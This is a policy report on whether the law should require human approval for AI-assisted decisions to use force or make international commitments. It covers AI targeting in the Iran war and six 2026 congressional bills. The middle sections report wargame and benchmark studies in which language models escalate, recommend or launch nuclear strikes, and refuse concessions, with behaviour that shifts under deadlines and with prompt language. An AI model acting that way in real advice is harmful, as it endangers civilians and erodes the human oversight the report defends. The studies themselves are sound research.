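# Human approval requirements for AI-assisted decisions on the use of force and international commitments

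## Who decides on force and international commitments today, and where AI enters

An approval requirement is a legal rule that prevents a decision or a system from going ahead until a named human authority has approved it. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions to use armed force and to make commitments to other states, and it is an open question whether they should adopt approval requirements for these decisions. A decision is AI-assisted when an official makes it based partly on an AI system's output, typically an analysis, a list of options, a recommended target or a draft text. Most of the concrete proposals for approval requirements come from the United States, where the law already divides the power to decide among several people and bodies.

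### War powers in the United States

The US Constitution splits the power over war between Congress, which declares war and raises, maintains and regulates the armed forces, and the President, who commands them. An early draft of 1787 would have given Congress the power to "make" war. James Madison persuaded the Constitutional Convention to write "declare" instead, so that a President could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, finds strong agreement at the founding that the President should not start a war alone. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court similarly held that a navy captain who captured a ship on the President's orders had broken the law, because the statute Congress had passed did not cover the capture.

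Practice is now very different. President Donald Trump ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, all without authorisation from Congress. Ruhl considers this a usurpation of a power that belongs to Congress alone. The executive branch has come to read the President's power as commander far more broadly, and since 1945 the courts have mostly stayed out of the dispute.

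Congress tried to regain authority over the use of force in 1973, after Vietnam, by passing the War Powers Resolution. *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026), from the legal news site JURIST, sets out the main terms. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities. If Congress does not authorise the operation within the next 60 days, the President must end it, with up to 30 more days solely to withdraw the troops safely. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* describes the law as letting a President begin military action without prior authorisation. Recent Presidents have acted on that view, but Ruhl reads the Constitution as allowing such action only in response to an attack or a similar emergency.

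The Iran war has tested the 60-day limit. Trump notified Congress on 2 March 2026, so the period ran out on 1 May. By then the two sides had agreed a ceasefire, and the administration argued that this had ended hostilities and stopped the 60-day count. JURIST's commentary rejects this, arguing that American forces still faced imminent hostilities. In July Trump wrote to Congress that military action had restarted, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026).

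On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing the President to withdraw from the war with Iran. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the two chambers had never before done this under the 1973 law. They used a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, many lawyers have doubted that such a resolution binds a President. The fighting resumed within weeks, and on 19 November the Senate rejected a similar measure by 51 votes to 48, according to IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026). On the traditional reading, American law already requires a human authority, Congress, to consent to a war, and the President went to war without that consent. A President could bypass a new approval requirement for AI-assisted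 decisions in the same way.

The chain of authority is clearer below the President. An order to use force normally passes from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters responsible for one region or function. For Iran, that is Central Command, under Admiral Brad Cooper. Trump ordered the campaign, and DefenseScoop reported that within ten days Cooper's command had attacked missile and drone sites, command facilities, ships and air defences. The White House could not choose every target, so commanders approve targets and delegate part of that authority to subordinates.

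### International commitments

Commitments to other states range from very formal to nearly casual. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the President concludes it without that vote. At the less formal end are joint statements, political declarations and memoranda of understanding that create no legal duty. Some of these matter a great deal. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states accepted Europe's borders and made promises on human rights, was not a treaty. For every kind of commitment, officials well below the President negotiate and write most of the text.

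### Starting a war and choosing a target

Resort to force means a state's decision to begin or widen armed action. It is subject to the United Nations Charter, which prohibits force with exceptions such as self-defence. An engagement decision is a decision to attack a particular target during an operation. International humanitarian law, which regulates how armies fight, governs these decisions. Trump's order of 28 February was a resort to force. A commander's choice to bomb one radar station the next morning was an engagement decision. The distinction can be unclear in the first hours of a war. On the first day, American and Israeli forces struck targets including Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and a decision to kill the head of a state is hard to separate from a decision to go to war with that state.

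Scholars and lawmakers have focused mostly on engagement decisions. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe a "prevailing preoccupation" with weapons that select their own targets and software that recommends targets to people. They argue for also studying what they call the war-room, where leaders decide whether to fight. In 2026 three members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, and for five years would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. It would exempt missile defence. Existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, also concerns weapons. Neither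 text seems to apply to a President who decides on war after reading an AI system's forecast of an enemy attack, because the President would not be using a weapon system.

Much of the debate is about how directly a person controls what the system does. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person does something, such as confirming a target. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example is a missile-defence battery in automatic mode with an operator ready to halt it.

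AI systems also differ in purpose. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. A decision-support system only informs or recommends. Erskine and Miller apply the same distinction to the start of a war. A state might in effect delegate the decision through automated self-defence, for instance if uncrewed submarines clashed or software answered a cyber attack with one of its own. Or leaders might consult a decision-support system and formally keep the final decision. A decision-support system therefore always has a human in the loop nominally, even if that person only clicks to approve.

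### Five ways AI enters a decision

"AI-assisted" covers a good deal, from a search tool to something close to a substitute for the official. It helps to separate five steps at which a system can enter:

1. It *gathers and summarises*: it collects information, sorts it and describes what it has found.
2. It *predicts*: it estimates what an adversary will do, or how an action will turn out.
3. It *recommends*: it proposes a course of action or ranks several.
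4. It *drafts*: it writes text that a person may then sign or send, such as an order, a cable or a clause of an agreement.
5. It *carries out*: it acts without a further human decision.

One product may do several of these. Their order only roughly reflects their influence, because a summary that leaves out an awkward fact can steer a decision as much as an explicit recommendation can.

The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, which is built by the data company Palantir and grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to sort drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the system gathers data. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Image-recognition models search live satellite and drone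 video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each, and analysts then check the labels. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time just getting hold of the data.

AI's use for prediction is harder to document. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power has tested systems for anticipating an adversary's attacks, and that Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces have done the same for attacks by the Taliban. A former technology chief on the Maven programme has described how language models, AI that reads and writes text, help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. These accounts concern tests and analysts' tools, and none shows a government going to war because of an AI forecast, though Erskine and Miller think a more direct role for AI in such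 decisions is "imminent and inevitable".

Once a user picks a target, Maven also proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike before ordering the attack from the same screen. In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

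The Iran war brought AI-assisted targeting to a scale no earlier campaign had reached. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. The first day's rate was about one target every minute and a half, but this doesn't show how long an officer spent on each, because planners must have prepared many of the targets beforehand. Some strikes went badly wrong, including one on a school in Minab. AI's role in that strike remains unclear.

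Admiral Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. He confirmed that his command uses "a variety of advanced AI tools", but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name them. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has publicly described Maven's role, but Claude's part in the war is known mainly from press reports.

All of that help went to engagement decisions. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former State Department official Steven Feldstein, who says commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. In his view, the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

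AI's role in the Venezuela raid is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by the Greek outlet To Vima, that the US military used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Defense Department declined to comment. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute over the limits on Claude's use when the Journal's report appeared. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* points out that it is not clear how the military used Claude. It might have summarised intercepted messages or compared plans for the assault, and an approval rule could reasonably treat those two uses very differently. The Journal's report did not establish at which of the five steps the military used the model.

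The clearest example of AI used for drafting is StateChat, a chatbot the State Department introduced for its own staff in 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98 per cent of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helped pay for StateChat, says that it speeds up research and drafting and that users report saving an average of two hours a week. These savings are users' own estimates, published by a backer of the project, and they don't distinguish internal memos from text meant for a foreign ministry. The U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) describes StateChat as a tool for information up to the level "Sensitive But Unclassified", so unclassified talking points and early drafts of an agreement could pass through it, but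 classified negotiating positions should not.

There appears to be no documented case of AI carrying out a decision to start a war or bind a state. Some defensive weapons can fire automatically at incoming missiles, but much of that automation is older than today's AI, and it concerns single engagements. In diplomacy, automated action is so far only an ambition. In September 2025 the State Department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said the department was looking at "AI agents that will take actions for humans", according to Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025). Such agents would go beyond StateChat, which at the time could translate, answer questions and help with similar tasks, while an employee took any action that followed.

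## Whether the law should require human approval at all

People already make the final decision to start a war or sign an agreement, so supporters of an approval requirement have to show what it would add. They make four arguments, for which the evidence is uneven: that someone must answer for the decision, that a constitution gives the decision to particular people, that states owe each other care before they use force, and that AI models may be biased towards escalation.

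### Someone has to answer for the decision

Voters, courts and legislatures can hold a person accountable for a bad war or a bad agreement, but not software, which loses nothing when a war goes wrong. If the law requires a named official to approve the decision, investigators know afterwards whom to question. The official knows beforehand that they could be questioned, and so has a reason to read the papers carefully.

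Requiring human approval adds little accountability at the highest level of government, because nobody doubts who ordered the war on Iran. The case for it is stronger at lower levels, where an analyst accepts a summary, a contractor configures the model and a commander acts on the result. Requiring a record of who approved each target and what the system had shown them would make it easier to establish AI's part in a strike like the one on the school in Minab. But the law could also be unjust if it made an official responsible for approval who had neither the time nor the information to judge, and who then took the blame in place of the people who bought or built the system.

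Toni Erskine, co-author of *Computer says, "war"*, worries that leaders who rely on a system's assessment may feel that it has taken over part of the judgement, and that the duty of restraint now lies somewhere else. Erskine calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility. Such leaders may stop acting as though they are responsible, even though their responsibility hasn't changed.

Erskine also describes a risk of false certainty. Some states read international law as allowing force against an imminent attack, so a forecast that puts the chance of an attack at 80 per cent could look like permission to strike first, although the number is only an estimate from past cases. Over time, a government that hands much of its analysis to software might lose some of its ability to learn from mistakes and to respond when other states condemn it.

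An approval requirement directly addresses misplaced responsibility because it assigns the decision to a particular person. It does much less about false certainty, since an official can sign in good faith after reading a bad forecast. It does almost nothing to restore skills that a ministry has lost over ten years. These are all theoretical predictions that Erskine offers for others to test.

### The constitution says who decides

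Constitutions give the power to start a war or conclude a treaty to particular people, usually ones voters can remove. If a President routinely adopted whatever an AI system recommended, the President would still legally hold that power, but the people who designed the system and wrote its instructions would exercise much of it.

Presidents have always depended on advisers, and the Constitution does not tell them how to take advice. But a President can question an adviser, and Congress can call many advisers to testify. A language model will also explain its answer on request, but nobody can be sure that the explanation describes how it reached that answer. Several agencies may use the same model, and they could then agree only because it made the same error for each of them.

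Madison's wording left the President free to repel a sudden attack, and later Presidents have often justified military action as a response to an imminent threat. Systems that forecast attacks would give Presidents more such threats to cite. A law that required only the President's approval would not stop a President from using a forecast to justify bypassing Congress. To protect the role of Congress, the law would have to give its members the forecast and the evidence behind it.

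### The care that states owe each other

The UN Charter's exception for self-defence does not address the case of a state that fires on a neighbour in the honest but mistaken belief that it is under attack. On a strict reading, the state has broken the law, however careful it was. Several governments seem to prefer a more lenient reading. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for an attacking aircraft, and the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and others appeared to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded that the law may allow for a mistake in an on-the-spot defensive reaction, provided the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable.

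If that is the law, a state that uses AI in self-defence must be able to show reasonable care. Suppose two countries each send out armed uncrewed submarines. One country's submarines use sonar to inspect the other's, which respond by jamming it. The first submarines treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and the second reply with missiles. Each step follows from an instruction that looked sensible on its own, and nobody on either side chose to fight. Both governments could have foreseen such an encounter, so neither could easily call the fighting an accident beyond its control.

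A rule that a person must approve the missiles would interrupt the chain of events. But most of the care comes earlier, through sound training data, realistic tests, break-in attempts by the state's own hackers, and trials against a rival autonomous system. An official who has a few seconds to approve a shot from a badly tested vessel adds little to this. On the strict reading, approval would not excuse the state, and on the softer reading, a careless approval could count against it. The duty of care therefore supports approving the system before deployment at least as much as approving each shot.

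The law is still unsettled, and there is little state practice. It also covers only the responsibility of states. A state is responsible for what its armed forces' machines do whether or not a person approved, so a government that wants to hold individual officials responsible too has to provide for that in its own law.

### How models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have mainly used wargames and benchmarks to test whether models favour escalation. In wargames, players act as governments in an invented crisis. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that researchers put to many models.

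In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single language model control eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The model chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers gave more points to more violent actions and tracked the total. All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and none showed a statistically significant move back towards peace. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. Such attacks made up about 0.2 per cent or less of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, and about 7 per cent of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

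Such scores are hard to interpret without human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams as advisers to the President during a crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 took 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 took ten and GPT-4o nine. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. The models also failed to simulate the effect of personality, since their choices did not differ significantly whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

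All of those models are now obsolete, and tests of later ones have produced sharply different results on nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical (limited) nuclear strikes occurred in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. A model's move ended in all-out nuclear war three times, but the model had deliberately chosen it only once. In the other two cases, a random "accident" built into the game escalated a lesser nuclear move to all-out war.

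The rules encouraged much of this, because the side that took the more forceful step gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios in which a real country faced a decision. The models recommended one option from a short list. With variations and repeats, this produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

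Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the opposite extreme, using a board game in which a nuclear launch always wins and the enemy cannot retaliate. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every version. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, and was 37 per cent when the added instruction was to reason in Japanese.

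All three of these recent tests included GPT-5.2. The model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time without a deadline and every time with one. In Touchent's game, it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version. The same model can look cautious or reckless depending on what the researchers ask and what they reward.

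The models' recommendations also vary with the country they are advising. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) put 66,473 questions, built from 400 scenarios, to seven models. When the only options were force and no force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. In the later nuclear benchmark, by contrast, models suggested a nuclear threat or strike least often to the United States, at about 10 per cent, and most often to North Korea, at 31 per cent. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

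The evidence on international commitments is thinner and just as mixed. In the 2025 tests, every model favoured cooperation, such as joining or keeping an agreement, more than 75 per cent of the time for each of the five main countries. In the 2026 tests, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected arms-control cooperation about 70 per cent of the time. The answer format probably explains part of this. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a few arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions, as a human negotiator might well do.

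### What the games say about advice to real leaders

In these experiments, the models either played the leader or chose from a list of options. None of the experiments gave a leader a model's advice and recorded what the leader did. In a government, a model is more likely to summarise reports or estimate an enemy's intentions, and it will work with classified documents and operators' instructions that the researchers did not have. Jensen and colleagues caution that a system set up this way may behave differently from the plain models they tested.

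There are also few comparisons between models and people. *Human vs. Machine* makes one, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes systematic comparisons with human decisions in realistic geopolitical simulations as scarce. Without them, nobody can say whether current models are more warlike than the officials they would advise. The scenarios have no agreed correct answers either. A model that recommends more threats is not necessarily giving worse advice, since some threats prevent wars.

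The tests do show that the advice is unstable. For the nuclear benchmark, the researchers asked each model each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A President who reads only one recommendation cannot tell whether the model would give a different one if asked again. Consistent advice is not necessarily cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

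This is a good reason to keep a person between the recommendation and the decision, but Payne's 95 per cent figure is not evidence that AI advice will cause wars.

### Objections and replies

A law requiring human approval may change nothing, because humans already make these decisions. Jensen and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. This objection holds if the law asks only for some person's consent, which any use of a decision-support system already involves, but not if it specifies who must approve, what that person must see and what record they must leave.

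Present practice may also change. Rivera and colleagues warned that officials could come to carry out a system's proposals with so little thought that the system would in effect make the decisions. A legislature that acts now can set the standard before that habit forms.

**Requiring human approval can slow a government down against a faster opponent.** How much the delay matters depends heavily on the decision. Governments usually plan wars over days or weeks and negotiate treaties over months or years, so an approval step makes little difference. When a missile is minutes away, the delay could be decisive.

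Targeting falls in between. Reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total in the Iran war, at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or seven officers working around the clock for a day. A large military has enough officers for that, and it can review fixed targets before the war begins. Mobile targets are harder, because a missile launcher may move before the officer finishes the review.

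Time pressure also affects the advice. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in Payne's games until it faced a deadline. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues for keeping some "slack" in decisions on force, so that officials have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. Renic compares decisions made without slack to the supply chains that ran without spare capacity and broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, slack is a military disadvantage if the opponent has none. A legislature that wants it should specify which decisions are worth delaying.

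**A tested machine may make fewer mistakes than a person**, and it does not panic or have grievances to avenge. Renic takes this argument seriously in an article that applies just war theory, the long tradition of argument about when war is morally acceptable, and in particular its principle that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. Leaders regularly overestimate their chances and underestimate the cost, and in 2022 both Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

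Renic still doubts that an AI system would judge better. Success for Ukraine could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and data from past wars with other aims may not help predict any of these. Morale and luck are hard to quantify. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the count of enemy dead and misjudged how long their opponents would keep fighting. Before NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, a system could have correctly predicted a quick military victory but missed the political collapse that followed.

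These examples are weaker evidence against AI than Renic suggests. Human planners made both mistakes, and an official can ask a model about the aftermath of a war as easily as about its first week. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to test such advice. Analysts can count how often an image-recognition model mislabels a truck. The tool that American special forces tried in Afghanistan reportedly predicted Taliban attacks with about 70 per cent accuracy, which its users could measure because attacks were frequent. Wars between states are too rare and too different from one another for analysts to measure a model's accuracy in this way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is currently no method for verifying whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

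The objection therefore has merit for narrow engagement decisions, where testers can measure error rates and a hurried human check might add mistakes, but it has little merit for decisions about whether to use force at all.

**Formal approval gives false comfort because an official can approve a decision without judging it.** Renic cites a report that Israeli personnel often spent only 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, add to the concern. Renic also warns of action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Software that constantly presents options could strengthen this bias.

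Approval without real review can be worse than no approval, because it lets a government claim more human control than it has and may make commanders more willing to use a system they would otherwise distrust. But without a requirement, the officer would still spend 20 seconds on the target and would have no legal duty to justify so short a review. The better response is to specify in the rule how much time and information officials must have, and then to check whether they ever refuse approval.

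**Better training clearly helps, but it doesn't replace human approval.** In the 2024 wargames, GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, while the version without safety training did so regularly. GPT-5.2 also had safety training, but it stopped showing restraint when it faced a deadline. Touchent's results show that testers who work only in English can miss a large change in behaviour. Developers may fix these faults in the next release, but nobody will know which others remain.

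Two of the arguments for approval would also hold even if the systems improved. A system that forecast wars perfectly would still have no mandate from voters, and no court could hold it accountable. Accountability and the constitutional division of powers are therefore a firmer basis for a requirement than the escalation results, which may change with every new model. Those who want better systems are right that much of the useful control comes before a crisis, when someone decides whether a system is good enough to use. The law can also require approval then, by making a named official responsible for the system before any commander or diplomat relies on it.

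## The forms an approval requirement can take

An approval requirement has to specify what the official approves, which could be a single attack, a system before anyone uses it, or a set of limits within which a system may act. In 2026 members of Congress introduced six bills on military AI that together contain seven forms of human control, and an advocacy group has proposed an eighth. Some of these forms are looser than strict approval, but lawmakers offer them as ways to reach the same goal.

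Five of the bills are from the Senate. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act* in March. Four more followed in June: Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act*, Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act*, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act*. Don Beyer is the lead sponsor of the House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act*. All six place their duties on the Department of Defense. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons-Reed text and large parts of Kelly's into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law.

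### A ban on machine decisions

The simplest rule reserves a decision for a person by barring AI from making it. Every Senate bill except Kelly's has such a rule for nuclear weapons, but the wording varies. Slotkin's bill bars AI from "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", which covers only the last of the five steps at which AI can enter a decision. AI could still recommend the launch and draft the order. The Coons-Reed bill bars AI from "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allows it. Gillibrand's bill also forbids the use of AI to select nuclear targets, but elsewhere it lists that use among those a senior official must approve before deployment. A final text would have to remove this contradiction.

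A ban guarantees that a person acts, but that person may act without thinking the decision through. A President who read a model's recommendation and ordered the launch a few seconds later would comply with both the Slotkin and Coons-Reed bans.

Bans also become vague once they cover more than one physical act. Gillibrand's bill would make it Defense Department policy that AI "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force or detention. An officer who accepts every recommendation can always claim to have exercised judgment, and the bill has no test for when a system has replaced that judgment.

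### Sign-off on each decision

A stricter rule requires a named person to answer for each attack. Schiff's HALO Act comes closest, requiring the Secretary of Defense to ensure that a designated commander is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" and exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The commander stays accountable however much the AI contributed to finding the target. The weapon system must also record the target data, the decision logic and the operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators would have these records and the name of the accountable commander, provided the law covered the software involved.

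The words "or class of engagements" weaken this a good deal. The bill does not define a class, so "all strikes on air-defence sites this week" might be one, and one named person could be accountable for hundreds of attacks. Being accountable for an attack also differs from approving it beforehand. The HALO Act requires the commander to conduct a new review only when the system would go beyond what the commander has already authorised, for example by attacking a new kind of target.

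Beyer's bill mentions approval but does not require it. When the armed forces use an AI-enabled system to kill intentionally, the Secretary must provide for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". A human in the loop would have to act each time, while approval could mean consenting once, in advance, to a whole mission, and oversight might mean only that somebody is watching. Because of the "or", the Secretary can choose the weakest of the three, and an officer who monitors a dozen armed drones on one screen would probably satisfy the law.

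The bill's supporters seem to expect more than that. Sofia Guerra of the campaign group Win Without War warned about "rubber-stamp approvals" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), a co-sponsor of the bill. As written, the bill would not guarantee even that kind of approval. It does require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force, so investigators would at least know who those people were. A drafter who wanted approval of each target could delete the two alternatives and list the exceptions separately.

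Real sign-off on every target takes a lot of officers' time (167 hours for 1,000 targets in the example), so commanders will want to approve targets in batches. A statute should specify how large and varied a batch can be.

### Written approval of a system before deployment

A law can instead require approval of the system itself, before any commander relies on it. Under Gillibrand's bill, the Department could not deploy a "high-consequence" AI application until a senior official "determines in writing" that it meets the bill's requirements. The official must rank no lower than an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The official has to ensure that the Department has done eight things:

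- tested the application realistically
- reviewed it for compliance with law and policy
- documented its intended uses and known failures
- written procedures for operators to override it
- planned for its failure
- set up logs that investigators can use
- arranged to monitor it after deployment
- prepared training and doctrine

The Secretary must normally notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of each category of application. The notice must summarise the tests and identify the people accountable for decisions. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary may send it up to 48 hours after deployment.

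This requires a senior official to attach their name to the claim that the system works, at a time when no attack is under way. The main loophole is that the Department has to complete the eight steps only "as appropriate to the application". An official in a hurry could decide that realistic testing was not appropriate for a tool that only ranks targets. The notice to Congress also covers only the first deployment in a category, so the committees might never receive one for a later, quite different targeting model.

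The Coons-Reed bill would require the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to review a system twice. The Under Secretary would first check, before prototyping or formal development begins, that the design can allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second review would take place in consultation with the Vice Chairman before the armed forces receive the system. By then, the Department would need to have demonstrated, with the actual controls and training, that the system can allow such judgment.

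The early review is valuable because changing a design is much cheaper than changing a finished weapon. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar argument and wants certification even before the Pentagon awards a contract. The developer would have to supply a description of the training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. ARI cites the example of Maven, whose image-recognition models had learned from footage of the Middle East and Afghanistan. They were of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until the developers added satellite images of that country. An official who had approved Maven for Afghanistan would have known nothing about how it would perform in Ukraine.

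Under Coons-Reed, an approval lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant", which the operative sections do not define. A supplier could replace the underlying model several times in that period and describe each version as similar. The HALO Act is much stricter about variants. The old approval does not cover a variant if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ materially. The act also requires three senior officials to agree at each of its two reviews. Any one of them can block a system, but requiring three signatures also makes it easier for each official to blame the others.

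Kelly's bill gives the task to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon office that tests weapons under realistic conditions. The Director is not responsible for buying the weapon, which is an advantage. But the requirement would cover only weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision. The Director must confirm that people can supervise the weapon or stop it "when appropriate given system design". This standard is circular, because engineers who designed the weapon to work without supervision could argue that supervision is not appropriate. The office may also lack staff to do the work, since Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

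Slotkin's bill makes approval an exception to a ban. It would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but the Secretary of Defense could waive the ban for a particular system for up to a year. The Secretary could not delegate the waiver and would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system is no more likely than trained people doing the same job to depart from the commander's intent. Congress would have to be notified within five days of the waiver.

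The comparison with people is a sensible answer to the argument that a tested machine may make fewer mistakes, but it only works if someone has measured how often trained operators get the same task wrong. The Secretary can also renew the waiver, and the text does not clearly limit how many times.

A model that passed every test before approval can still recommend attacking the wrong building months later, so system approval works best alongside some control over individual attacks.

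### Standing authorisation within limits

A commander can also approve attacks in advance by setting limits within which a system may act. This is a kind of predelegation, or authority given in advance to act when stated conditions are met. Gillibrand's bill would require the Secretary to certify that the autonomous weapons it permits operate only within "defined temporal, geographic, environmental, and operational constraints". A weapon that could not finish an attack within those limits would have to stop or request input from its operator. The HALO Act also limits the set of targets and requires a commander to review the case before the system widens that set.

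Such limits make the commander think about the attack beforehand, and engineers can test whether the weapon stops at the boundary. They suit a drone that may lose contact with its operator because of enemy jamming.

Neither bill specifies how wide the limits may be. A commander could set limits by authorising a drone to attack six particular missile launchers in one valley until 6 p.m., or by authorising attacks on any military vehicle within 300 kilometres for a month. The HALO Act's definition of a "specific target group" could help, because it covers a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, and excludes a general type, such as every tank of a certain model. However, the Act's clause on limits doesn't use that term. It refers only to "a designated set of potential targets", which could well include every tank of that model.

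Congress has had similar trouble with its own standing authorisations. In September 2001 it authorised force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks, without an end date or a list of countries. Presidents relied on that law for two decades to justify using force, including against groups that had not existed when Congress passed it.

### Supervision with the power to stop

A supervision rule requires only a human on the loop. Kelly's bill requires that a commander or operator be able "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Such a rule is not strictly an approval requirement, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

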